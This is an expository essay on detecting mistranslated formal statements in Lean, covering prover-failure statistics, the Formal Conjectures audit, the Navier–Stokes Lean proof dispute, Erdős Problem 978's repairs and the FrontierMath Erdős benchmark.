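In the earlier hypothetical calculation, only about 1% of the statements that the first prover failed to settle were faulty. But that calculation counted only faults that make a statement easy to settle. Suppose instead that a list of 1,000 open statements contains 50 with such a fault, 50 with a fault that leaves them as hard as the intended problem, and 900 that are sound.

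| Prover | Settles, of the 50 easy faulty statements | Settles, of the other 950 | Faulty share of the statements left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Weak, or on a small budget | 10 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Strong | 40 | 1% | 6.3% |
| Finds every shortcut | 50 | 1% | 5.3% |
| Finds every shortcut and solves many real problems | 50 | 20% | 5.3% |

A weak prover's failure says almost nothing, because it would have missed most of the shortcuts anyway. A strong prover's failure is worth more, but the faulty share can't fall below 5.3%, or 50 in 950. After a failure, the odds of a fault change by this factor:

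(1 − success rate on faulty statements) ÷ (1 − success rate on sound ones).

For faults that create a shortcut, the strong prover's factor is 0.2/0.99, or about 0.2. If a fault leaves the problem equally hard, the factor is 1 for any prover, however strong, because its two success rates are the same.

In the last row of the table, the prover settles 10 of the 50 equally hard faulty statements, so it returns 10 substantial proofs or disproofs of the wrong claims. Nobody would suspect an error from their length, as nobody did with Problem 75.

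### The audit of 100 statements

The audit mentioned earlier gives some idea of how real faults divide between these kinds. The 100 statements are a random sample of those that the repository did not mark as open. According to *Formal Conjectures*, 50 are solved research problems, 34 are test lemmas, 9 are basic facts about definitions and 7 are textbook results. The audit combined fixes already made in the repository with further checks by people and language models. It found 14 unfaithful statements:

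| Effect of the fault | Statements | Could attacking the statement expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a valid problem at least as hard | 7 | No |
| Unprovable as written | 4 | Yes, if the prover finds a disproof |
| Too weak, with a trivial shortcut | At most 2 | Yes, if somebody notices that the proof is too easy |
| Too weak, without a trivial shortcut | At least 1 | Probably not |

Prover results could therefore have flagged at most about 6 of the 14, or 43%. This figure comes from adding 4 and 2 and is not reported in the paper. With only 14 cases, the true share could be from roughly 20% to 70%. Any faults the audit missed were probably subtle shifts in meaning, which would make the share lower.

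The paper doesn't break down the 14 by type. But nearly all of the repository's test lemmas have a checked proof, so the four unprovable statements are probably among the 50 solved research problems, which would make 8% of those problems unprovable as stated. Open problems resemble the solved ones more than they resemble test lemmas, though provers have also been run on them more persistently.

On solved problems like these, as with PutnamBench, a strong prover's failure is itself a sign of a fault. No prover can prove the four unprovable statements, so they are always among its failures:

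| System | Proved | Not proved | Unprovable share of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one answer without tools | 22.2 | 77.8 | 5% |
| AlphaProof, smaller budget | 43.1 | 56.9 | 7% |
| AlphaProof, 16 times that budget | 48.7 | 51.3 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools | 68 | 32 | 13% |
| Hypothetical prover that misses only two provable statements | 94 | 6 | 67% |

The first two columns of numbers, except for the last row, come from *Formal Conjectures*, and the percentages follow from them. Even Claude Opus 5, the best system in that comparison, failed on about seven provable statements for every unprovable one. Reading its 32 failures would still be less work than reading all 100 statements, but it would miss any faulty statement that Claude Opus 5 had proved.

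A disproof would be much clearer evidence than a failure, yet standalone AlphaProof returned none in its runs, which included 80 attempts on the four unprovable statements. AlphaProof may not have been looking for disproofs, so this doesn't show that it is bad at finding them. *Formal Conjectures* reports a disproof rate of 0% for these runs, which suggests that AlphaProof could have returned one, and describes it as regularly attempting disproofs across the repository. However, the paper's description of the set-up for these runs doesn't mention negations or how much of the search went to them.

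If AlphaProof did attempt the negations, its failure to expose any of the four faults through a disproof is discouraging, though four statements are too few to judge a method by. The reason for the failure is also unclear, because a false statement can be difficult to disprove and these runs used only AlphaProof's tree search, without its optional extra training on each problem.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

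The proof that OpenAI announced about the Navier–Stokes equations took so much work that nobody could have suspected a faulty statement on the grounds that the proof was easy. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean formalization of the claim that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time (roughly, that a smooth flow can break down). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and that formalizing and checking it took another 17 hours.

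Two later claims about the Lean version sound contradictory. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean theorem is the repository's own statement with only technical changes. On 6 October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argued that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

Lean code can show that a theorem is correct without checking the written proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows this theorem to be correct. They don't say whether the written proof is correct, only that Lean has not checked it.

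They illustrate the difference with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a false proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the polynomial equals 1. The user asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, although the original argument was wrong.

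OpenAI's proof has two documented mismatches. One is in a lemma that solves the equation Nφ = F for a smooth function F of two periodic variables, where N = (√2 − 1)∂₁ + ∂₂. The written proof bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

The reason is visible in the Fourier series. To find φ, one divides each coefficient of F by a number that can be as small as a constant over |k|, where k is the frequency. This can enlarge the coefficient by a factor proportional to |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by a further factor proportional to |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4), which leaves terms of size 1/|k|³, and these have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and sums terms of size 1/|k|⁴.

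The other mismatch is in a bound on an integral involving the pressure, which is a step towards showing that two solutions must be equal. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities in a region. The Lean bound also depends on the gradient of that difference, and the Lean proof uses a different argument.

Neither mismatch affects the theorem. F is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as either version needs, and Lean accepted the whole proof, so the Lean argument doesn't require the stronger bound. But a mathematician who wants to use the written lemma with four derivatives can't cite the Lean code to support it. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, and adds that the discrepancy doesn't make either version right or wrong. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity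 learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find the 166-page manuscript very hard to read.

The dispute doesn't settle whether the formal statement is faithful to the official problem. Reusing an existing statement doesn't settle this by itself either, as with the Jacobian conjecture. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had independently compiled the Lean files, audited their axioms and confirmed that the files match the official wording.

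That wording may differ from what most people mean by the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one would count. Under A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, which OpenAI claims to have proved, solutions can break down when a suitable smooth force is allowed. A breakdown without a force would also prove C or D, since the force can be zero, but a breakdown with a force does not settle the unforced question. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that most people mean the unforced versions and that OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible only through a "controversial loophole". If C and D count as too weak, an easy proof did not expose the fault, since exploiting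 it took an enormous search.

The mismatches also weaken the protection that a known proof usually gives against errors in the formal statement of a solved problem. If the statement is too weak, a prover that is free to change the argument may find an easier proof that avoids the step that would have exposed the fault. *Formal Conjectures* says the risk of misformalization remains "until a full proof is provided", but a full proof is a good test of the statement only if somebody compares it with the intended argument.

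### What the impossibility result covers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in a particular sense, no program can translate all mathematics faithfully. In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial p with integer coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but r exists only if such an n exists.

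The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no least n for which it has no solution. A Lean translation can still define n as that minimum using `sInf`, which returns the junk value 0 when no such n exists. Then r is 1 and Lean accepts the identity, although the original definition was meaningless.

The theorem is that if k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether such an n exists. This is true even if the algorithm can consult a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem (whether any given program eventually stops). Adding more layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition makes the problem harder, without limit. Therefore, no translator can always return either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists.

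The theorem is narrower than Bastounis and colleagues suggest when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". It applies to a system that must answer every case correctly, not to a translator that may answer "I don't know". It also concerns only whether a definition refers to anything. Most of the errors that contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed were wrong quantifiers, missing hypotheses and misread Lean types, and the theorem does not establish how hard those are to avoid.

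The theorem also doesn't stop a prover from exposing particular faults. In the example, a tester can ask for a proof that a suitable n exists, and a prover should refute that claim at once with the solution (n, 0).

The theorem does imply that provers can never settle some cases, however much compute they have. If Lean proves only true statements about whether such an n exists, then for some polynomials it can prove neither that n exists nor that it doesn't. Otherwise a computer could decide every case by listing all possible Lean proofs until one of them settled it, which the theorem rules out. Nothing suggests that such cases are common among the statements people want to formalize. In practice, a prover is much more likely to fail because its compute is limited.

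### Errors in shared definitions

Several statements that use the same faulty definition can all look plausible because they agree with one another. The faulty definition of odd coefficients was easy to expose because no polynomial satisfied it, but a definition that is only slightly wrong may pass every obvious test.

*Formal Conjectures* describes a directory of 251 files with definitions and lemmas that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Some of these files define the density of a set of natural numbers and include proofs of basic properties, such as the density of the even numbers. Suppose a formalizer confused upper density with lower density. The proportion of numbers up to n that belong to a set may keep rising and falling as n grows. The upper density is the highest level to which the proportion keeps returning, and the lower density is the lowest.

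If the file defined upper density with the formula for lower density, the even numbers would still have density 1/2, finite sets would still have density 0, and adding numbers to a set would still never lower its density. But every theorem about sets of positive upper density would cover fewer sets. For example, Szemerédi's theorem says that every such set contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions (evenly spaced numbers). The faulty version would cover only sets of positive lower density, but it would still be true and hard to prove, so its proof would not arouse suspicion.

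A better test uses a set whose upper and lower densities differ. For the numbers with an odd number of binary digits, the upper density is 2/3 and the lower density is 1/3. A prover could expose the error by proving that the definition gives the wrong value for this set, and that one lemma would check the definition for every statement that uses it. Running the prover on those statements one by one might never expose the error.

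Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. If the error is in a definition, though, the later theorems are still true as written, and the kernel has still checked their proofs. But the theorems no longer mean what their names suggest, which is harder to notice than a broken proof.

They also describe Meta's report that it translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. For one of the books, Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined those formalizations and judged that none was accurate. Meta had checked for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. This is one reader's judgment of one book, but it shows that a high count of verified declarations doesn't guarantee accurate statements.

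How hard a mistranslation is to catch depends less on the length of the proof than on the number of definitions in the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check its statement in a minute. Bastounis and colleagues mention Anthropic's formalization of the theorem, which took 13 million lines, as a sign of how hard mistranslations will be to catch. But an odd definition in those lines can't change what the statement means.

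### Statements that survive many attacks

Many provers can fail to settle a faulty statement if it is close to the intended problem and equally hard. Their failures make it look like a hard open problem, which people can easily mistake for a sign that the statement is correct, especially if the problem is famous.

Repairs increase the share of faulty statements that are as hard as the intended problem. In the hypothetical list, that share rises from half of the 100 faulty statements to about 83% of those that remain after the strong prover's run and the repairs that follow. A second run will therefore expose few new faults, and the maintainers may conclude that the list is almost clean when about 6% of the unsettled statements are still wrong.

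Repeating the same test with the same prover also usually adds little. On the smaller budget, AlphaProof's ten runs proved 43.1 of the 100 audited statements on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.2. If each statement had an independent 43% chance in every run, the standard deviation would be about 5. It is smaller because AlphaProof proves nearly the same statements every time. Ten failures on one statement therefore usually provide little more evidence than one, but a different prover or a different test, such as removing a hypothesis, could still expose a fault.

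The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have since chosen a second set of 100 open statements, partly because they are highly confident that these are correct. *Formal Conjectures* doesn't explain how they judged this. Their confidence is well founded if specialists read each statement against its source, but if it rests partly on how long AlphaProof has failed to settle a statement, it is justified only for faults that AlphaProof could have found.

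## What should follow a surprising proof or disproof?

When a prover settles a problem that people believed to be hard, somebody has to find out whether the result answers the intended question. The following steps are in rough order of cost, so that specialists only have to look at results that survive the cheap checks:

1. Run an independent checker against a trusted copy of the statement. This guards against a bug in the first checker and against a submission that altered the theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, accept a solution only if Comparator does, and they run Comparator in a separate container with a clean copy of Lean that the prover cannot touch.
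2. Read the witness or counterexample, if there is one, and look for values such as 0, 1 or the empty set. This takes minutes and little knowledge of the field. It would have been enough to expose the first version of Problem 728, where the proof sets n = 1.
3. See which hypotheses, definitions and lemmas the proof used. A proof that avoids the difficult part of the problem may have settled a different one.
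4. Compare the formal statement with the original source as well as with the text beside it in the Lean file. For Problems 75 and 918, the error came from a paper by Erdős, and another of his papers had the correct wording.
5. Search the literature. An old solution can explain an easy proof without any fault in the statement. A published theorem that contradicts a new disproof is strong evidence of a misformalization.
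6. Ask someone who knows the problem. Buzzard wanted this before anything else in Nguyễn's thread about Problem 124, and it was outside experts who recognized the error in Problem 75.
7. Repair the statement and run the prover again, on the new statement and on its negation. The first repair may not be enough, as the two counterexamples to Green's question showed.

Completing the list is worthwhile even after one step reveals a fault, because the statement may have a second, unrelated fault, as Problem 124 did.

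### What the proof relies on

Terence Tao found an error through the third step in January 2026. He was reviewing a project's blueprint graph, a diagram of which lemmas each theorem depends on, and saw that the two final theorems about Problem 392 had no connection to the other lemmas about it. Their AI-written proofs were also suspiciously short (Tao, 2026, *Fixing a sign error in Erdos 392*).

One of these theorems is about writing n! as a product of factors no larger than n. The problem is to use *at most* n − n/log n factors, up to a smaller error term, but Tao had asked for *at least* that many. The ordinary product 1·2·3·…·n has n factors, so it immediately proves the faulty version. The fact that the proofs didn't use the lemmas people had prepared was probably a better clue than their length. A strong prover might also find a short proof of the correct statement, but it would be surprising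 if that proof needed none of those lemmas.

A theorem can also assume too much. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence had its system formalize the paper behind OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about distances. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard recounts that he and his colleague Thomas Browning read the Lean version and found it proved only that the counterexample exists if a certain deep theorem of number theory holds. A list of the axioms used doesn't reveal such an assumption, because the assumption is a hypothesis of the theorem, not an axiom. Proving such results can be most of the work of formalization. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the written proof is 18 pages long, and a later full formalization took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

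Some short proofs pass this kind of inspection. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is that a graph with n ≥ k vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k vertices. GPT-6 Astra proved it in Lean in 2026, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof as "surprisingly short and elegant".

Suppose a graph has n vertices and m edges and does not contain some tree T on k vertices. We can count the ways to order the vertices and then pick a neighbour of the first one. Each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and the degrees add up to 2m, so the count is 2m·(n − 1)!. An induction on the tree shows that, without a copy of T, the count is at most (k − 2)·n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

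This argument uses the missing tree, reaches exactly the conjectured bound, and involves no degenerate case. A mathematician can also follow it without Lean, so a fault in the formal statement is unlikely to explain why it is so short.

### The repair cycle in Formal Conjectures

Formal Conjectures has made several of these steps routine. A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews every submission, and AlphaProof attempts it before the maintainers merge it. *Formal Conjectures* notes that contributors wrote the early statements entirely by hand but now use AI tools for most new ones, so reviewers and AlphaProof now have more machine-written text to check for errors.

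After the merge, AlphaProof and other provers periodically attempt proofs and disproofs. A person inspects any result on an open conjecture, including one from outside Google DeepMind. If the result answers the intended question, the maintainers reclassify the problem as solved. If it exposes a fault in the statement, they revise it, and the provers can then try the new version.

When the error is in the source, correcting only the Lean file would leave the next reader to repeat it. The maintainers therefore pass corrections on, and Bloom regularly clarifies the wording on the Erdős Problems website as a result.

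Constantly correcting the statements would make it hard to compare provers, because two scores could refer to different statements. The maintainers therefore publish frozen versions with names like `bench-v1-lean4.27.0`, where `v1` is the version of the problems and `lean4.27.0` is the version of Lean. The Lean version matters because an update to Mathlib can change what a statement means, or add a theorem that makes the statement easy to prove.

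The maintainers never correct a frozen version. They put repairs in the next version, where each test set keeps the same problems but may state some of them differently. Known faults therefore stay in the old version. For example, the four unprovable statements in the audit of 100 limit every prover to a score of at most 96% on that set in `bench-v1`. That is acceptable for comparing provers, but anyone who wants to solve an open problem should work from the current repository.

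### Erdős Problem 978

Problem 978 needed several rounds of repair. A number is m-power-free if no m-th power greater than 1 divides it. For instance, 12 is not 2-power-free (or squarefree) because 4 divides it, but it is 3-power-free. The original question was about a polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients that does not factor:

"Are there infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k-2)-power-free?"

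The new question continues a theorem from *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (Erdős, 1953), which proves that, with certain exceptions, f(n) is (k − 1)-power-free infinitely often. Erdős added that he could not prove that n⁴ + 2 is squarefree infinitely often, which is the k = 4 case of the new question.

*Problem #978*, a copy of the website's text from January 2026, requires k to be greater than 2 and not a power of two. It also requires the leading coefficient to be positive. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, the documentation page for the Lean file, and a later version of the same page show how the formal statement then changed:

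| Version | Degree k | Prime powers that must not divide every value | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, January 2026 | k > 2, not a power of two | None mentioned | False for x³ + 2 |
| Lean, March 2026 | k > 2 | (k − 1)-th powers | False for x³ + 2 |
| Lean, May 2026 | k > 3, not a power of two | (k − 1)-th powers | False for a polynomial of degree 5 |
| Wording in *Formal Conjectures* | k > 3, not a power of two | (k − 2)-th powers | Excludes n⁴ + 2 |

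The condition k > 3 is necessary because k − 2 is 1 when k = 3. A number is 1-power-free only if nothing greater than 1 divides it, so f(n) would have to be 1 or −1. A cubic polynomial takes each of those values at most three times. For example, n³ + 2 is 1 or −1 only when n = −1.

The condition in the third column is necessary because a fixed number can divide every value of a polynomial even when its coefficients have no common factor. Consider

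f(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) + 8.

For any whole number x, the product of five consecutive numbers is a multiple of 120, so f(x) is a multiple of 8 = 2³. Here k − 2 = 3, so f(x) is never 3-power-free. The polynomial has degree 5 and does not factor, since it does not factor even modulo 3. The January version is therefore false for it too.

The May version also fails to exclude this f. It requires only that no (k − 1)-th power of a prime divides every value, and f(0) = 8 is not divisible by the fourth power of any prime. So f satisfies all the hypotheses, but the conclusion is false. The file still gives the answer as `True`, which may be right for the intended question but is wrong for this statement. The condition used the exponent from Erdős's 1953 theorem, which the wording in *Formal Conjectures* changes to k − 2.

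The positive leading coefficient makes no difference in Lean, because f(n) and −f(n) have the same divisors. It only ensures that f(n) is eventually positive, which is the usual assumption in such questions.

### Excluding the example Erdős asked about

The exclusion of powers of two also comes from the 1953 theorem. The largest number that can divide every value of a degree-k polynomial whose coefficients have no common factor is k!, and the exponent of 2 in k! is k minus the number of 1s in the binary form of k. This exponent equals k − 1 only when k is a power of two, so 2ᵏ⁻¹ can divide every value only in those degrees. Erdős excluded only the polynomials whose values are all divisible by 2ᵏ⁻¹, but the website and the later Lean file exclude every polynomial whose degree is a power of two.

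Excluding powers of two is wrong for the new question, because it leaves in some impossible cases and removes legitimate ones. The exponent is at least k − 2 whenever k has at most two 1s in binary, which includes 5 and 6. One legitimate case is n⁴ + 2, which equals 2 at n = 0, so no square of a prime divides every value, and nothing obvious prevents it from being squarefree infinitely often. The Lean file keeps n⁴ + 2 as a separate question, but the general statement also excludes x⁸ + 2, which is just as legitimate. *Problem #978* lists the question as settled for k ≥ 9, so 4 and 8 are two of the five degrees that remained.

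With the right exponent, the condition on prime powers makes the exclusion unnecessary. *Powerfree Values of Polynomials* (Heath-Brown, 2011) states the general conjecture for m-power-free values, with m at least 2, assuming only that for every prime p, some value of f is not divisible by pᵐ. Setting m = k − 2 gives a version of Problem 978 that excludes the impossible cases and keeps n⁴ + 2.

Adding conditions until the known easy proof or disproof fails is risky. Many different conditions may block the same counterexample, and the prover's failure doesn't show which one the author intended. A repair therefore needs other support, such as a sentence in the source or the way specialists state the problem. It also helps to list a few examples that the problem must cover, ideally ones the author named, and to check after every repair that they still satisfy the hypotheses.

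### Who decides what Erdős meant?

Nobody can ask Erdős what he meant, so people have to rely on indirect evidence, which is good for Problem 978. Hooley, describing the 1953 theorem in *On the power free values of polynomials* (1967), calls the condition on fixed divisors an "obvious necessary condition", and Heath-Brown calls the corresponding condition "obviously necessary". Specialists may omit a condition they find obvious, so restoring this one is unlikely to change what Erdős meant.

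In other cases several readings are plausible. Problem 741 uses "density" without specifying which kind. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density remains open. These results are compatible, and they don't show which kind Erdős meant.

Such ambiguities affect how many problems a prover can be credited with solving. *Formal Conjectures* credits AlphaProof Nexus with resolving nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count nine statements belonging to seven problems, and they consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The other three are Problem 741, Problem 12, where the system settled two of the three parts, and Problem 138, where it settled only a variant.

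Bloom often makes the final decision because he maintains the website, though he relies on its forum, where commenters worked out the real version of Problem 728. His judgement is well informed, but deciding after a proof appears is risky. If people always conclude that Erdős meant whichever version is still open, no prover can ever solve one of his problems. It is fairer to keep each plausible reading as a separate statement and credit the prover with the one it settled. Formal Conjectures encourages contributors to include alternative versions for this reason, as in its file for Problem 124.

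### FrontierMath Erdős

Another solution is to decide what is intended before the provers start. The research organization Epoch AI did this for its benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, released on 1 September 2026. Bloom selected 68 conjectures in advance from the 652 problems then open on his website. He chose those that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

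When a problem was not well-posed, as with Problems 138, 208 and 812, he picked the one question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. He could still have misjudged what Erdős meant, but which version a model in the benchmark had just solved could not have influenced him. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem became three conjectures, one for each possible number of colours.

Fifty of the 68 formal statements come from the Formal Conjectures repository. Where the repository had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. An AI system wrote the other 18, and he reviewed each against the original problem. Epoch AI still warned at the launch that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors might remain, and said it was looking for more expert reviewers.

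The first results did not suggest many shortcuts. Each model could submit either a proof or a disproof, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the four other models settled none. In further attempts with varying budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more, including the Erdős–Sós conjecture.

Of the five, Problem 74 deserved a closer look because its disproof was relatively cheap. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in all six attempts, once for only $47. The problem is about infinite graphs that are almost bipartite, which means that one can colour each finite piece with two colours after deleting a few edges. If f(n) is the number of deletions allowed for a piece with n vertices, the conjecture was that, for every f that tends to infinity, some such graph needs infinitely many colours.

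The Lean disproof shows only that the conjecture fails for *some* f, which could have been a strange function allowed only by a gap in the statement. But Adamczewski and Bloom report that the argument seems to work when f(n) is about log n/log log n, an ordinary function, and that three colours are then enough for every such graph. The six disproofs also appear to contain three different arguments. The witness is therefore not degenerate, and the result answers the question Erdős and his co-authors asked.

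According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The page reports no faulty or corrected statements. This is a good sign for a set with 18 machine-written statements, though the benchmark was only two months old. It is weaker evidence about the 51 conjectures still open, because nobody yet had a proof or disproof of them to inspect.
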